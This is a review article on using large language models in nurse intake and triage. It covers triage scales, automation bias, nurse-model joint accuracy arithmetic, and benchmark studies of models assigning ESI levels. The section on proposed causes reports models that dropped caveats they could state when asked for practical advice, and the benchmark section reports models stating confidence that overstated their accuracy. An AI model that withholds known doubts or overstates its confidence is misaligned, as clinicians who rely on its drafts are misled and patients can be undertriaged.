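# Large language models in nurse intake and triage: overreliance, automation bias and human confirmation

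## How nurse intake and triage work, and where a language model enters

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. During intake, which happens just before triage or alongside it, someone collects the patient's complaint, history and vital signs in person, by telephone or in writing. Nurses do much of both. Hospitals, clinics and advice lines are now starting to give parts of this work to large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to have a nurse approve the output at the end. How well that approval works depends partly on what nurses could see, hear and ask when they did the whole job themselves.

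### Desk, telephone and inbox

At an emergency department desk, a nurse can identify the gravest cases in a few seconds by looking and touching. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) notes that appearance, effort of breathing, the pulse and the feel and colour of the skin may be all a nurse needs to recognise someone who must have treatment at once. The nurse asks all other patients questions, takes their vital signs and decides who goes first.

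A nurse on a telephone advice line cannot see or touch the caller. According to *Safety in Teletriage by Nurses and Physicians*, callers want to know whether their symptoms are urgent, and the nurse advises them when and where to get care. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a study of Dutch out-of-hours centres, divides the call into two phases: gathering information, then determining how urgent the problem is and what care is needed. Nurses listen for nonverbal cues and build a mental picture of the caller. The integrative review *The telephone nursing dialogue process* reports that some touch the same place on their own body while checking with the caller where it hurts. Protocols guide the conversation, but *Exploring the role of nurses in after-hours telephone services in regional areas*, a scoping review, reports that nurses also need a high level of clinical judgement and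 should not follow algorithms slavishly.

Messages that patients send to a clinic's inbox may not be read until much later. *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal*, a qualitative study in outpatient cancer care, describes a department that created the post of "in-basket management" nurse to read, triage and answer them. Elsewhere the first reader is typically a medical assistant or care coordinator, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*. Sometimes nobody sorts the messages. For *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, researchers interviewed and observed eight doctors and three nurse practitioners. Six of the 11 did no prioritising outside the folder for items that colleagues had already marked as urgent, and the preferred strategy was to clear the list in order. A model that flags urgent messages in an inbox like that adds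 a missing step, whereas at the emergency desk it becomes part of triage that a nurse already performs.

### The triage scales

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order, and a yes to either of the first two determines the level.

| Decision point | Question | Result |
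|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? | Yes: level 1 |
| B | Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or in severe pain or distress? | Yes: level 2 |
| C | How many kinds of resource will staff need before they can discharge, admit or transfer the patient? | Two or more: level 3. One: level 4. None: level 5 |
| D | Are the vital signs outside the limits? For adults: heart rate above 100, breathing rate above 20, oxygen saturation below 92% | Yes: reconsider, and raise the level if warranted |

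The nurse counts resources, which are kinds of test or treatment. A blood count and a urine test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, prescriptions and simple dressings don't count. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat who needs a throat culture is therefore level 4. A 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen who will need blood tests, fluids and a scan is level 3. The nurse has to predict these needs, drawing on memory of what similar patients needed.

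Question B depends most on the nurse's judgement. The handbook's examples of high risk include chest pain that suggests a heart attack, signs of stroke, and fever in someone on chemotherapy, but no list covers everything. If a patient's pain score is 7 out of 10, the nurse must consider level 2 but doesn't have to assign it. The Emergency Nurses Association cites an accuracy of about 43% for nurses at this point, from a 2021 study of machine-learning triage by Ivanov and colleagues, and 59% for ESI levels overall. It also warns that colleagues may press the triage nurse to assign a less urgent level because the department is full. The person who confirms a model's output can therefore be wrong and works under some pressure, so a test of nurse and model together also needs to measure how well the nurse does alone.

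The main alternative, common in Europe, is the Manchester Triage System. Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues (2017), in *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, describe its 52 flowcharts for complaints such as "Headache" or "Shortness of breath". Each flowchart lists signs, called discriminators, from most to least dangerous. The nurse picks a flowchart and works down the list, and the first sign present determines the patient's category. Unlike ESI, the system sets a maximum wait for a doctor in each category: 0, 10, 60, 120 or 240 minutes.

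Software has been part of Manchester triage for years. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* describes a computerised Dutch version that let nurses overrule the category when they disagreed with it, which is already a kind of confirmation step.

### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference standard does, and overtriage means rating a patient as more urgent. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020, before language models were involved. They found undertriage in 3.3% of visits and overtriage in 28.9%. Although undertriage was uncommon overall, the scale's sensitivity for critical illness was 66%, so it missed about one critically ill patient in three.

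The researchers behind these figures judged the nurse's triage level in hindsight, by comparing it with the care the patient went on to receive. A level 2 patient who turned out to need a single test therefore counts as overtriaged, even if the nurse's concern was reasonable when the patient arrived. Rates vary with the standard used. Zachariasse and colleagues based theirs on vital signs, treatment and what happened to the patient afterwards, and found undertriage in 6.2% to 14.1% of adults across three European hospitals and overtriage in 26.9% to 44.0%. For AI triage tools in primary care, the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports undertriage from 2% to 17.2%, and notes that the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition limited to harm. A vendor's undertriage rate therefore means little unless the vendor explains how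 it measured undertriage.

The two errors affect different people. An undertriaged patient waits longer and may get worse while waiting. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 patients with three time-sensitive emergencies. Among those with bleeding around the brain, undertriaged patients waited 118 minutes for an order for blood pressure medication, compared with 85 minutes for correctly triaged patients, though the difference for a head scan was only 2.4 minutes. Undertriaged patients with a tear in the aorta waited 48 minutes for a beta-blocker order, compared with 31, and stayed in the department about an hour longer. For STEMI, a form of heart attack that doctors recognise from the electrocardiogram, the difference in the wait for an electrocardiogram order was less than a minute. Every hospital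 in the study had a protocol for triage nurses to get an electrocardiogram quickly, which probably helped these patients more than their triage level did.

An overtriaged patient, by contrast, reaches a doctor sooner. *Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care* points out that in busy departments this makes other patients, who may be sicker, wait longer. Harm spread across many patients is easy to overlook, and a model that rates everyone one level more urgent will look safe to anyone who checks only undertriage. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, put both kinds of error on one scale with a weighted harm index. To build any such index, someone has to decide how many needless alarms equal one missed emergency, and clinicians can reasonably disagree about that.

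### Language models and older triage scores

A language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing to predict what text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. The same model can hold a conversation, shorten a document or give reasons for a triage level. It can also produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucination. Wong and Wong warn that in triage, hallucination could lead to an urgency level based on fabricated reasoning or outdated rules. To reduce this risk, their system retrieves the local triage guideline and similar past cases for the model to use.

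Hospitals had predictive triage software before language models. A typical machine-learning tool takes fixed fields, such as age, heart rate and a complaint code from a menu, and returns a probability or an acuity level. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (Aqtam, Shouli and Alkorom, 2026) describes triage tools that predict acuity from patient data, and mentions a Jordanian pilot in which nurses already worried about opaque algorithms and automation bias. Ivanov and colleagues' program also processed clinical text, so the distinction between these tools and language models is not strict.

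Studies of nurses using software cover both fixed-field scores and language models, and findings about one do not automatically apply to the other. A fixed-field score ignores any information that has no field, but it cannot invent or drop a symptom while rewording a sentence. A nurse checking a score has one number to assess, while a nurse checking a language model's summary has a paragraph to assess, and the error may be an omission.

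### Four jobs for the model

When a model questions the patient, the nurse receives a finished set of answers and can't hear the patient's breathing or the pause before a reply, or ask another question during the exchange. Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, draw on interviews with Swedish primary care nurses who had moved to text-based triage and missed what the researchers called the "clinical ear". More information does not always make up for this loss. In a separate chat-based pilot that they cite, nurses were unsure how to weigh symptoms that patients had ticked on the intake form but that were unrelated to the stated complaint.

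A second use for the model is summarising. The nurse reads a summary in place of the patient's own words and cannot tell from it what the model left out, whereas an alert reader may notice that an invented detail seems odd. Other parts of the software can also use the summary. In Wong and Wong's system, the model condenses the nurse's triage note, then uses the condensed version to choose guideline sections and find similar cases, so a symptom omitted from the summary cannot influence either search.

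When the model proposes an acuity level, the nurse sees a number and usually some reasons. The nurse no longer sees the case without a suggested answer, and may not see how close the decision was. Wong and Wong's model makes three provisional recommendations, one each from the risk assessment, the guideline and the past cases, then reconciles them into one category. A designer could show the nurse the provisional recommendations as well as the final category, or only the final category.

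Language models draft replies mainly in the inbox. The nurse reads a polite, complete message instead of composing one, and composing is when a person notices that a question needs asking first. The draft also contains a triage decision. "Please book an appointment this week" is an urgency rating, even though the screen shows no number and nobody has asked the nurse to confirm one.

A hospital can use one model for several of these jobs in a row. For example, the model might interview the patient, summarize the interview, and suggest a triage level based on the summary. The nurse who then judges that level may not have witnessed any of the earlier steps.

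### What confirmation can get wrong

The model's output is a draft until a clinician accepts, edits or rejects it. In the confirmation step, a clinician must approve the output before it takes effect. Tools that work this way are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Regulators define the term more narrowly.

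Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice, as when a nurse enters the model's draft level of 4 for a patient who should be level 2. It can also lead to omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Overreliance is the broader term for accepting output when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting output when it is right, and it also harms patients, since a nurse who overrides every draft discards the correct ones too. The accuracy of nurse and model together therefore depends on how often the model errs, how often the nurse catches those errors, and how often the nurse replaces a correct draft with a wrong answer.

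Luo and Lu argue in an opinion article that nurses increasingly confirm decisions already made by an algorithm whose logic they had no part in shaping. The article does not measure how often nurses approve wrong decisions.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a 61-year-old woman who is having a heart attack comes to an emergency department and types into a tablet that she has been exhausted since the morning, feels sick and has an aching jaw. The model's follow-up questions cover vomiting, fever and medicines. Its summary omits the jaw pain: "61-year-old woman, fatigue and nausea since this morning, no vomiting, no fever." The draft triage level is 4, which assumes she will need only blood tests. The nurse has nine people waiting. He takes her vital signs, which are normal, reads the summary, finds the level plausible and confirms it.

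Nothing about her is exotic. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that cardiac events can show themselves as fatigue, nausea or weakness without the classic chest pain, and tells triage nurses to pay close attention to female patients. Luo and Lu add jaw pain to that picture, and note that algorithms trained largely on male-typical cases can miss it. With all three complaints in front of him, the nurse would have had good grounds to stop at question B and choose level 2. The error could have come to light at several points:

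1. During the questioning, the model could have followed up on the jaw. When did it start? Does it come on with effort? Does the pain spread?
2. At the summary, the tablet could have shown the woman the text and asked whether anything was missing, or software could have matched each complaint she typed against it.
3. At the draft level, the number was doubtful even without the jaw. Blood tests plus fluids or an injection for the nausea make two resources, which is level 3.
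4. At the desk, before reading the draft, the nurse could have asked her what was wrong. She would probably have mentioned her jaw again.
5. At the vital signs, a heart rate of 104 would have triggered question D. Hers was 92, and the normal readings made the draft look better.
6. At the confirmation step, he could have opened her original words. Whether a nurse with nine people waiting does so may depend on whether they are on the same screen.
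7. After confirmation, a rapid electrocardiogram could still have found the heart attack, if the local protocol covers women with fatigue and nausea. Among the STEMI patients whom Sax and colleagues studied in 2025, about a fifth did not have chest pain as a leading complaint. A nurse who looked in on the waiting room could also have raised her level if she got worse.

The nurse made a commission error when he accepted the 4. He also made an omission error when he didn't think of the heart because nothing on the screen pointed to it. It is harder to tell whether automation bias caused either error. Another nurse who read the same summary with no level attached might also have chosen 4, and the accuracy figures for question B suggest that some nurses would have under-triaged her even if the jaw symptom had been shown. To separate the model's influence from ordinary human error, researchers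 have to compare nurses' decisions with and without the wrong draft.

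## Theory and models of why a reviewer accepts wrong output

Much of the theory about why a reviewer accepts wrong output comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, who had to supervise imperfect machines long before nurses had to confirm a language model's drafts. Clinical researchers have since borrowed this theory.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described two opposite failures: misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that could have helped. In triage, these failures are overreliance and underreliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated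 controllers and so undermined their benefits.

Lee and See explain these failures largely through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude does not always predict reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because switching it on takes too long. A nurse may confirm a model's draft despite distrusting the model, because the queue is long. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot measure how often nurses accept wrong drafts.

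Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and functional specificity, which is how far the person trusts each function of the system separately. Both matter in triage because nurses confirm the model's output one patient at a time. Suppose a model is right for 95% of adults with injuries and 60% of feverish infants. A nurse who trusts it to be right about 85% of the time for every patient may be right about its average accuracy, but will still accept too many of its drafts for infants.

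### Attention

Researchers used to study complacency (monitoring a machine less closely than it needs) separately from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that the two overlap, with attention playing a central part. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

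Their findings are discouraging for a hospital that plans to solve the problem with training. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either. Automation bias also affects teams, so a second reviewer looking at the same screen may not help much.

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) systematically reviewed research on how often the bias occurs, what influences it and what might reduce it, drawing on several fields but concentrating on healthcare. They note that most research shows better overall performance with decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. According to *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the trade journal PSQH, they found conflicting evidence on the effect of experience: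 clinicians rely less on technology as they grow more experienced and confident, but familiarity with a device can also lead them to doubt their own instincts. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are susceptible, since they do not claim that experts are as susceptible as beginners.

A reviewer can notice a conflict and still trust the machine, so inattention does not explain every case. PSQH also describes a nurse who took a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet, noticed that the cabinet's screen did not match the patient's medication record, and assumed the screen was correct. The patient's doctor had ordered the epilepsy drug Dilantin, but the patient received a dose of the heart drug diltiazem. Staff discovered the error only the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

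### Four proposed causes

Automation bias occurs with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study in which physicians showed it in their diagnostic reasoning even when the model was wrong. The cause is less certain, and most proposed explanations come from work on older tools.

One reason reviewers accept wrong output is that checking it takes effort. A nurse can accept a summary in a second, but to find out whether it omits something, she has to read the patient's original answers, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious disease consultations, argues that people tend to choose what takes the least mental effort and often accept a machine's output at face value. It cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which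 clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. The article's claim that the same errors will occur with language models is only a prediction based on such tools.

Disagreeing with the machine also creates extra work and risk for the reviewer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to document and justify her decision, reassure the patient, and risk liability if the tool turns out to be right. Triage software that asks for a written reason only when the nurse changes the level would likewise make disagreeing more work than agreeing.

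Workload is the second proposed cause, and the evidence for it is mixed even with older tools. Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts that competing tasks will reduce monitoring. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that found omission and commission errors but no effect of task complexity or interruptions. This counts against the idea that reviewers always do worse when they are busier. But a full waiting room for a whole shift is a different burden from an interruption during an experiment, so the result does not settle how workload affects triage nurses. For nurses confirming a language model's drafts, the effect of workload is an inference from these older studies.

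The third is that errors are rare. If a model is seldom wrong, clinicians may become less vigilant over time and miss its few mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this vigilance decrement. A nurse who confirms 60 drafts in a shift from a model that is right 95% of the time will see about three wrong ones, and may never learn which they were. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending. It also says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. In triage, the closest equivalent is a draft level of 4 or 5, so the bias would mainly cause undertriage. This too extrapolates from older decision support to language models.

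The last cause, fluent text that sounds sure, is the most specific to language models, and researchers have tested parts of it. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed out this limit in 92% to 100% of answers when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice on the same data. In most cases they restored the caution after a short request to reconsider, so they had been able to express the doubt but left it out. A triage draft is also practical advice, though Okumura tested no medical cases and no human readers.

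*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when their answer changed from right to wrong. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. Because the study compared only the presence and absence of the AI, it cannot show that the AI's assured wording was responsible. Sánchez (2026), in a review of AI and doctors' reasoning titled *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers assured wording a plausible cause but found no studies that had tested it directly. A direct test would give reviewers the same wrong draft in assured and in hesitant wording.

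### Measuring reliance

Whatever the cause, its effect on patients depends on two rates. Both start from the nurse's own judgement before she sees the draft.

Relative AI reliance covers cases where the nurse was first wrong and the AI right. It is the share of those cases in which she switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance covers cases where she was first right and the AI wrong, and is the share in which she kept her right answer. A nurse who does well on both accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. The accuracy of nurse and model together is then:

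Joint accuracy = P(both right) + P(nurse right, AI wrong) × self-reliance + P(nurse wrong, AI right) × AI reliance

P is the share of all patients in each group. The formula assumes that the final answer is always wrong when the nurse and the model are both wrong. This is slightly pessimistic on a five-level scale, because a nurse who first chose 4 and then saw a draft of 2 might settle on 3 and be right. The formula also assumes that nurses never abandon an answer that they and the model both got right. It does not apply when the nurse sees the draft first, because she then has no earlier judgement to keep or give up.

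In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a nurse assigns the right triage level to 80% and a model to 85%. If their errors are independent, meaning that the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the nurse is right, the patients divide as follows. The last two columns show how many end up with the right level under two patterns of reliance.

| First judgements | Patients | Right with self-reliance 0.65, AI reliance 0.64 | Right with self-reliance 0.35, AI reliance 0.77 |
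|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Nurse right, model wrong | 120 | 78 | 42 |
| Nurse wrong, model right | 170 | 109 | 131 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 867 (86.7%) | 853 (85.3%) |

The model alone would get 850 patients right. Nurses who more often keep their own judgement would add about 17 to that by reviewing its output, and more deferential nurses would add about three.

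The number of right judgements lost rises from 42 to 78, but the two totals differ by only 14 patients because the deferential nurses also accept more of the model's corrections. The 1.4-point difference understates the harm to patients if the lost judgements mostly concern emergencies that the model rated as minor, and the corrections mostly concern minor cases that the nurse had rated too high.

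To do better together than either would alone, the nurse must be more willing to accept the model's drafts when they are right than when they are wrong. Lee and See call this case-by-case discrimination "resolution". Suppose instead that whenever the nurse and the model disagree, she accepts its answer 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Her AI reliance is then 0.70 and her self-reliance 0.30, and the joint accuracy is 83.5%, which is between her accuracy and the model's. Any pair of rates that adds up to 1 gives a weighted average of the two accuracies.

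### When nurse and model make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that the nurse and the model make errors independently. A heart attack without chest pain, as in the invented case, is hard for both. If such cases are common among the errors, both will be wrong together more often than if their errors were independent. The next table keeps the nurse at 80% and the model at 85% and changes only how much their errors overlap.

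| Both wrong | Both right | Only nurse right | Only model right | Joint accuracy, rates 0.65 and 0.64 | Joint accuracy, rates 0.35 and 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent) | 680 | 120 | 170 | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| 90 | 740 | 60 | 110 | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| 150 (greatest possible overlap) | 800 | 0 | 50 | 83.2% | 83.9% |

With 90 shared errors, both groups of nurses do slightly worse than the model would alone, because they have fewer of its mistakes to catch and still reject some of its right answers. At the greatest possible overlap, the nurse is never right when the model is wrong, so every override either leaves the answer wrong or replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and the more deferential nurses do better. A hospital that knows only the two separate accuracies can't tell which row of the table applies to it. To find out, it would have to record the nurse's judgement and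 the model's for the same patients.

### A simulation for nursing

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, uses a computer simulation to study how accurate an AI must be to keep nurses' errors below a chosen limit. Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the AI, and it depends on the AI's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. The predicted error rate is reliance multiplied by the share of cases the AI gets wrong.

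For a novice on the most complex tasks, Tajima's coefficients reduce to reliance = 0.671 + 0.301 × accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the novice follows it in about 88% of cases, and the predicted error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%. For the error rate to fall below 10%, the AI must be right about 89% of the time. For a nurse with ten years' experience on simple tasks, the required accuracy is 81%.

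Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to nine data points from three experiments with 3,502 participants. The participants were laypeople recruited online who predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Two points come from an experiment by Lu and Yin, in which participants agreed with 64% of a system's predictions when it was right half the time and 66% when it was right 80% of the time. Tajima read the other seven by eye from published graphs of two experiments by Yin and colleagues. Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds rather than fitting them to data.

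The experiments mostly measured reliance by counting how often people's final answers agreed with the system's. This overstates reliance, because someone who ignores the system completely will still agree with it fairly often on a yes-or-no question.

The figure of 0.89 is also weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems. A nurse who followed every recommendation would need an AI that was right 90% of the time to keep errors below 10%. Tajima's novice follows about 94% of recommendations at that accuracy, which lowers the requirement by less than a percentage point. Tajima acknowledges that the equation's structure keeps the threshold within a narrow range, even though the fitted link between accuracy and reliance is very uncertain.

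The main version of the simulation assumes that nurses are always right when they override the AI, while a second version lets them be wrong. If novices are right 60% of the time on their own, the AI accuracy required on complex tasks rises from 0.894 to 0.917. The change is greater for experienced nurses on simple tasks, because they override the AI more often. If they are right only 70% of the time on their own, no level of AI accuracy brings the joint error rate below 10%. When Tajima instead let nurses catch wrong advice more often than in the main version, the AI accuracy needed to keep novices' error rate on complex tasks below 20% fell from 0.78 to 0.52. How well nurses tell right advice from wrong therefore affects the result far more than the exact link between accuracy and reliance, but neither was fitted to data.

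In the fitted model, reliance rises by only about two percentage points for every ten-point gain in AI accuracy. This increase is too small to cancel the benefit of better accuracy, so total errors keep falling as the AI improves. But brief experiments with laypeople can't show how months of nearly faultless drafts affect a nurse's attention to rare errors.

Tajima warns that the calibration used no nursing data and describes the thresholds as illustrative, more useful for comparing groups of users and tasks than as exact targets. Meeting a threshold would not justify using a system without testing it with nurses. Tajima puts the accuracy of general-purpose language models on complex clinical tasks at 50% to 70%, citing two 2024 publications, one of them about GPT-4. Those figures describe older models, but the equations work for any accuracy.

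### The argument over vigilance

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue that people are prone to err and that their vigilance is too unreliable to keep AI safe. They suggest designs that would help clinicians stay vigilant. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further and object to the division of labour itself, because they see "clinician in the loop" as a way of shifting responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already have little time or attention to spare. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Price, who warns that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings.

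A reviewer who is far from vigilant can still add something if her errors are independent of the model's. When only the nurse is right for 120 of every 1,000 patients, even the deferential nurses, with self-reliance of 0.35, correct the model's draft for 42 of them. But they also reject 39 correct drafts, so their net contribution is only three patients. Sánchez gives some reason to expect people and software to make different errors. People tire and anchor on a first impression, while a model doesn't tire but can rely on misleading shortcuts in its training data and fail when the patient population changes.

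The reply's arithmetic is sound, but it requires the nurse's judgement to be independent of the model's, and a hospital can easily undo that independence. A nurse who has spoken to the patient and chosen a triage level before seeing the draft has evidence that the model lacks. If she reads only the model's summary, she will miss whatever it omits, however attentive she is. Adler-Milstein and colleagues' scepticism therefore applies most strongly to inbox and tablet intake, where the summary may be all that the nurse sees.

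In the short term, Price proposes giving clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, backed by training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators and medical organisations to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant oversight. For triage, that would mean assessing how safe the model's drafts are if the nurse confirms every one.

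## Tests of language models on triage cases without a nurse

If nurses confirmed every draft, all the errors that the model makes alone would reach patients. Researchers estimate those errors by giving models old or invented cases and comparing the answers with a reference standard. Published results range from little better than chance to about as consistent as two expert nurses are with each other. Only part of this spread comes from the models, because the tests also differ greatly in their cases, prompts and standards.

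### Old cases from hospital records

In the preprint *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on data from all 16,107 adults who walked into a German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The models received the complaint category, vital signs and some other structured or free-text notes that nursing staff had already recorded, and did not question anyone themselves. Each model assigned an ESI level, which the researchers compared with the nurse's.

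They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, a common statistic for triage scales. It compares how far two raters actually disagree with how far they would disagree by chance, if each used the levels as often as before but handed them out to patients at random:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels, so a gap of one level counts 1, two levels 4 and three levels 9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a nurse and a model each put 20 of 100 patients at level 2, 50 at level 3 and 30 at level 4, and they agree on 70 patients. If they differ by one level on each of the other 30, kappa is 0.69. If they differ by two levels on 10 of those 30, kappa falls to 0.39, although they still agree on 70.

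Kappa in the German benchmark ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through the triage decision in structured steps reached the top of that range, and Benning and colleagues conclude that such prompting appears to matter more than a model's size or architecture. The models were also overconfident, and their stated confidence differed from their agreement with the nurse by 10 to 36 percentage points on average. When the researchers repeated cases, the output varied substantially in 23% of them. A nurse who sees only one draft cannot tell that another run might have produced a different level.

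Kappa counts a draft that is two levels too low the same as one that is two levels too high, so it cannot show whether a model's errors would delay sick patients or move well ones to the front. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) also examined the direction of errors in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* They tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, where emergency doctors rather than nurses had assigned the ESI levels. Kappa ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 in its "Instant" mode to 0.47 for DeepSeek v3.1, and all seven models overtriaged on average.

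The models also had to predict which patients would need admission. GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode missed admissions far more often than it predicted needless ones. A model can therefore rate patients as too urgent on average and still underestimate how many need admission.

The Greek study's figures are hard to apply to a working tool for two reasons. The researchers gave every model the same prompt, which asked for an ESI level, a clinic and an admission decision at once, and the German results suggest that a better prompt would have raised the scores. They also left out unusable answers, such as clinics that do not exist, and counting these as errors would have lowered the scores. Such answers made up 2.1% to 9.6% of cases, depending on the model, and in a real department those patients would still need a triage level.

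### Adding guidelines and past cases

Wong and Wong got much closer agreement in Hong Kong by having the model look up the local triage guideline and similar past patients. They tested DeepSeek-V3 with and without this retrieval on 236 visits from 2023. Two nurses with more than ten years' emergency experience set the reference level from the information available at triage, and a third settled their disagreements. Retrieval raised the model's kappa against the reference level from 0.80 to 0.90 and its share of exact matches from 54% to 80%. Kappa between the two nurses was 0.89.

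To count errors, Wong and Wong grouped the five categories into three bands: immediate, urgent and nonurgent. With retrieval, overtriage fell from 68 patients (28.8%) to 30 (12.7%). Undertriage went from four patients to three, but the band-by-band figures imply that the kind of error changed. Without retrieval, the model rated all 46 immediate patients correctly and undertriaged four urgent patients as nonurgent. With retrieval, it rated three of the 46 immediate patients as urgent. Urgent patients at that hospital typically wait about 32 minutes and nonurgent patients about 240, so it isn't obvious which set of errors is worse. The numbers are also too small to say that retrieval caused the shift.

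Ranking these studies by kappa would be misleading. Wong and Wong's plain model matched its reference in only 54% of cases but had a kappa of 0.80, while the leading models in Thessaloniki matched theirs in about 62% and had kappas no higher than 0.47. One likely reason is that Wong and Wong included extra patients from the rare categories. A wider spread of urgency raises the disagreement expected by chance, which raises kappa even if the model is no better.

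*Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026), a study from Lille, compares three programs trained on vital signs and recorded conversations between nurses and patients. The best one combined FlauBERT, a small French language model, with a conventional classifier, so it resembles an older triage score more than a chatbot. It matched a panel of senior doctors in 90% of cases, with 4.6% undertriage and 5.4% overtriage, but the test was weak.

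The model had also overfitted, meaning it had memorised its training cases instead of learning rules that carry over to new patients. It was right for all 526 patients it trained on and about half of the 131 held-out patients, which works out to 90% overall. The headline figure therefore seems to include the memorised cases, and the held-out accuracy of about 50% is a better guide to how the model would do on new patients.

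The sample was also narrow. Only 657 of the department's 73,236 visits had usable recordings, and they came from fewer than ten volunteer nurses. Four of the 657 patients were in the most urgent category, one of them in the held-out group, so the study provides almost no evidence about undertriage of the sickest patients. Lansiaux acknowledges the overfitting and the shortage of urgent cases and concludes that the program is not ready for clinical use.

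### What counts as the right level

Benning and colleagues scored the models against the decisions of the nurse who had done the triage. The Emergency Nurses Association cites an accuracy of about 59% for nurses using ESI. If that applies here, a model that never made a mistake would agree with the nurse in only about 59% of cases, and a model that reproduced her mistakes would score higher. She would also be unlikely to notice those mistakes when reviewing the model's output, since she makes them herself.

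A panel of experts removes some individual error, but it relies on the nurse's notes. If she left out a symptom, neither the panel nor the model can consider it, and the two may agree on the wrong level. Experts also differ among themselves, as in Lille, where the three doctors disagreed about 155 of the 657 patients before discussing them.

Lansiaux reports even lower agreement between the Lille nurses and the panel, with a kappa of 0.08, but this figure is inconsistent with the rest of the article. In the same analysis, about half of the nurses' triage levels were more than one step from the panel's, which would be around 330 patients. But when Lansiaux repeated the analysis without all such patients, only 47 were excluded. The result is therefore poor evidence that nurses triage badly.

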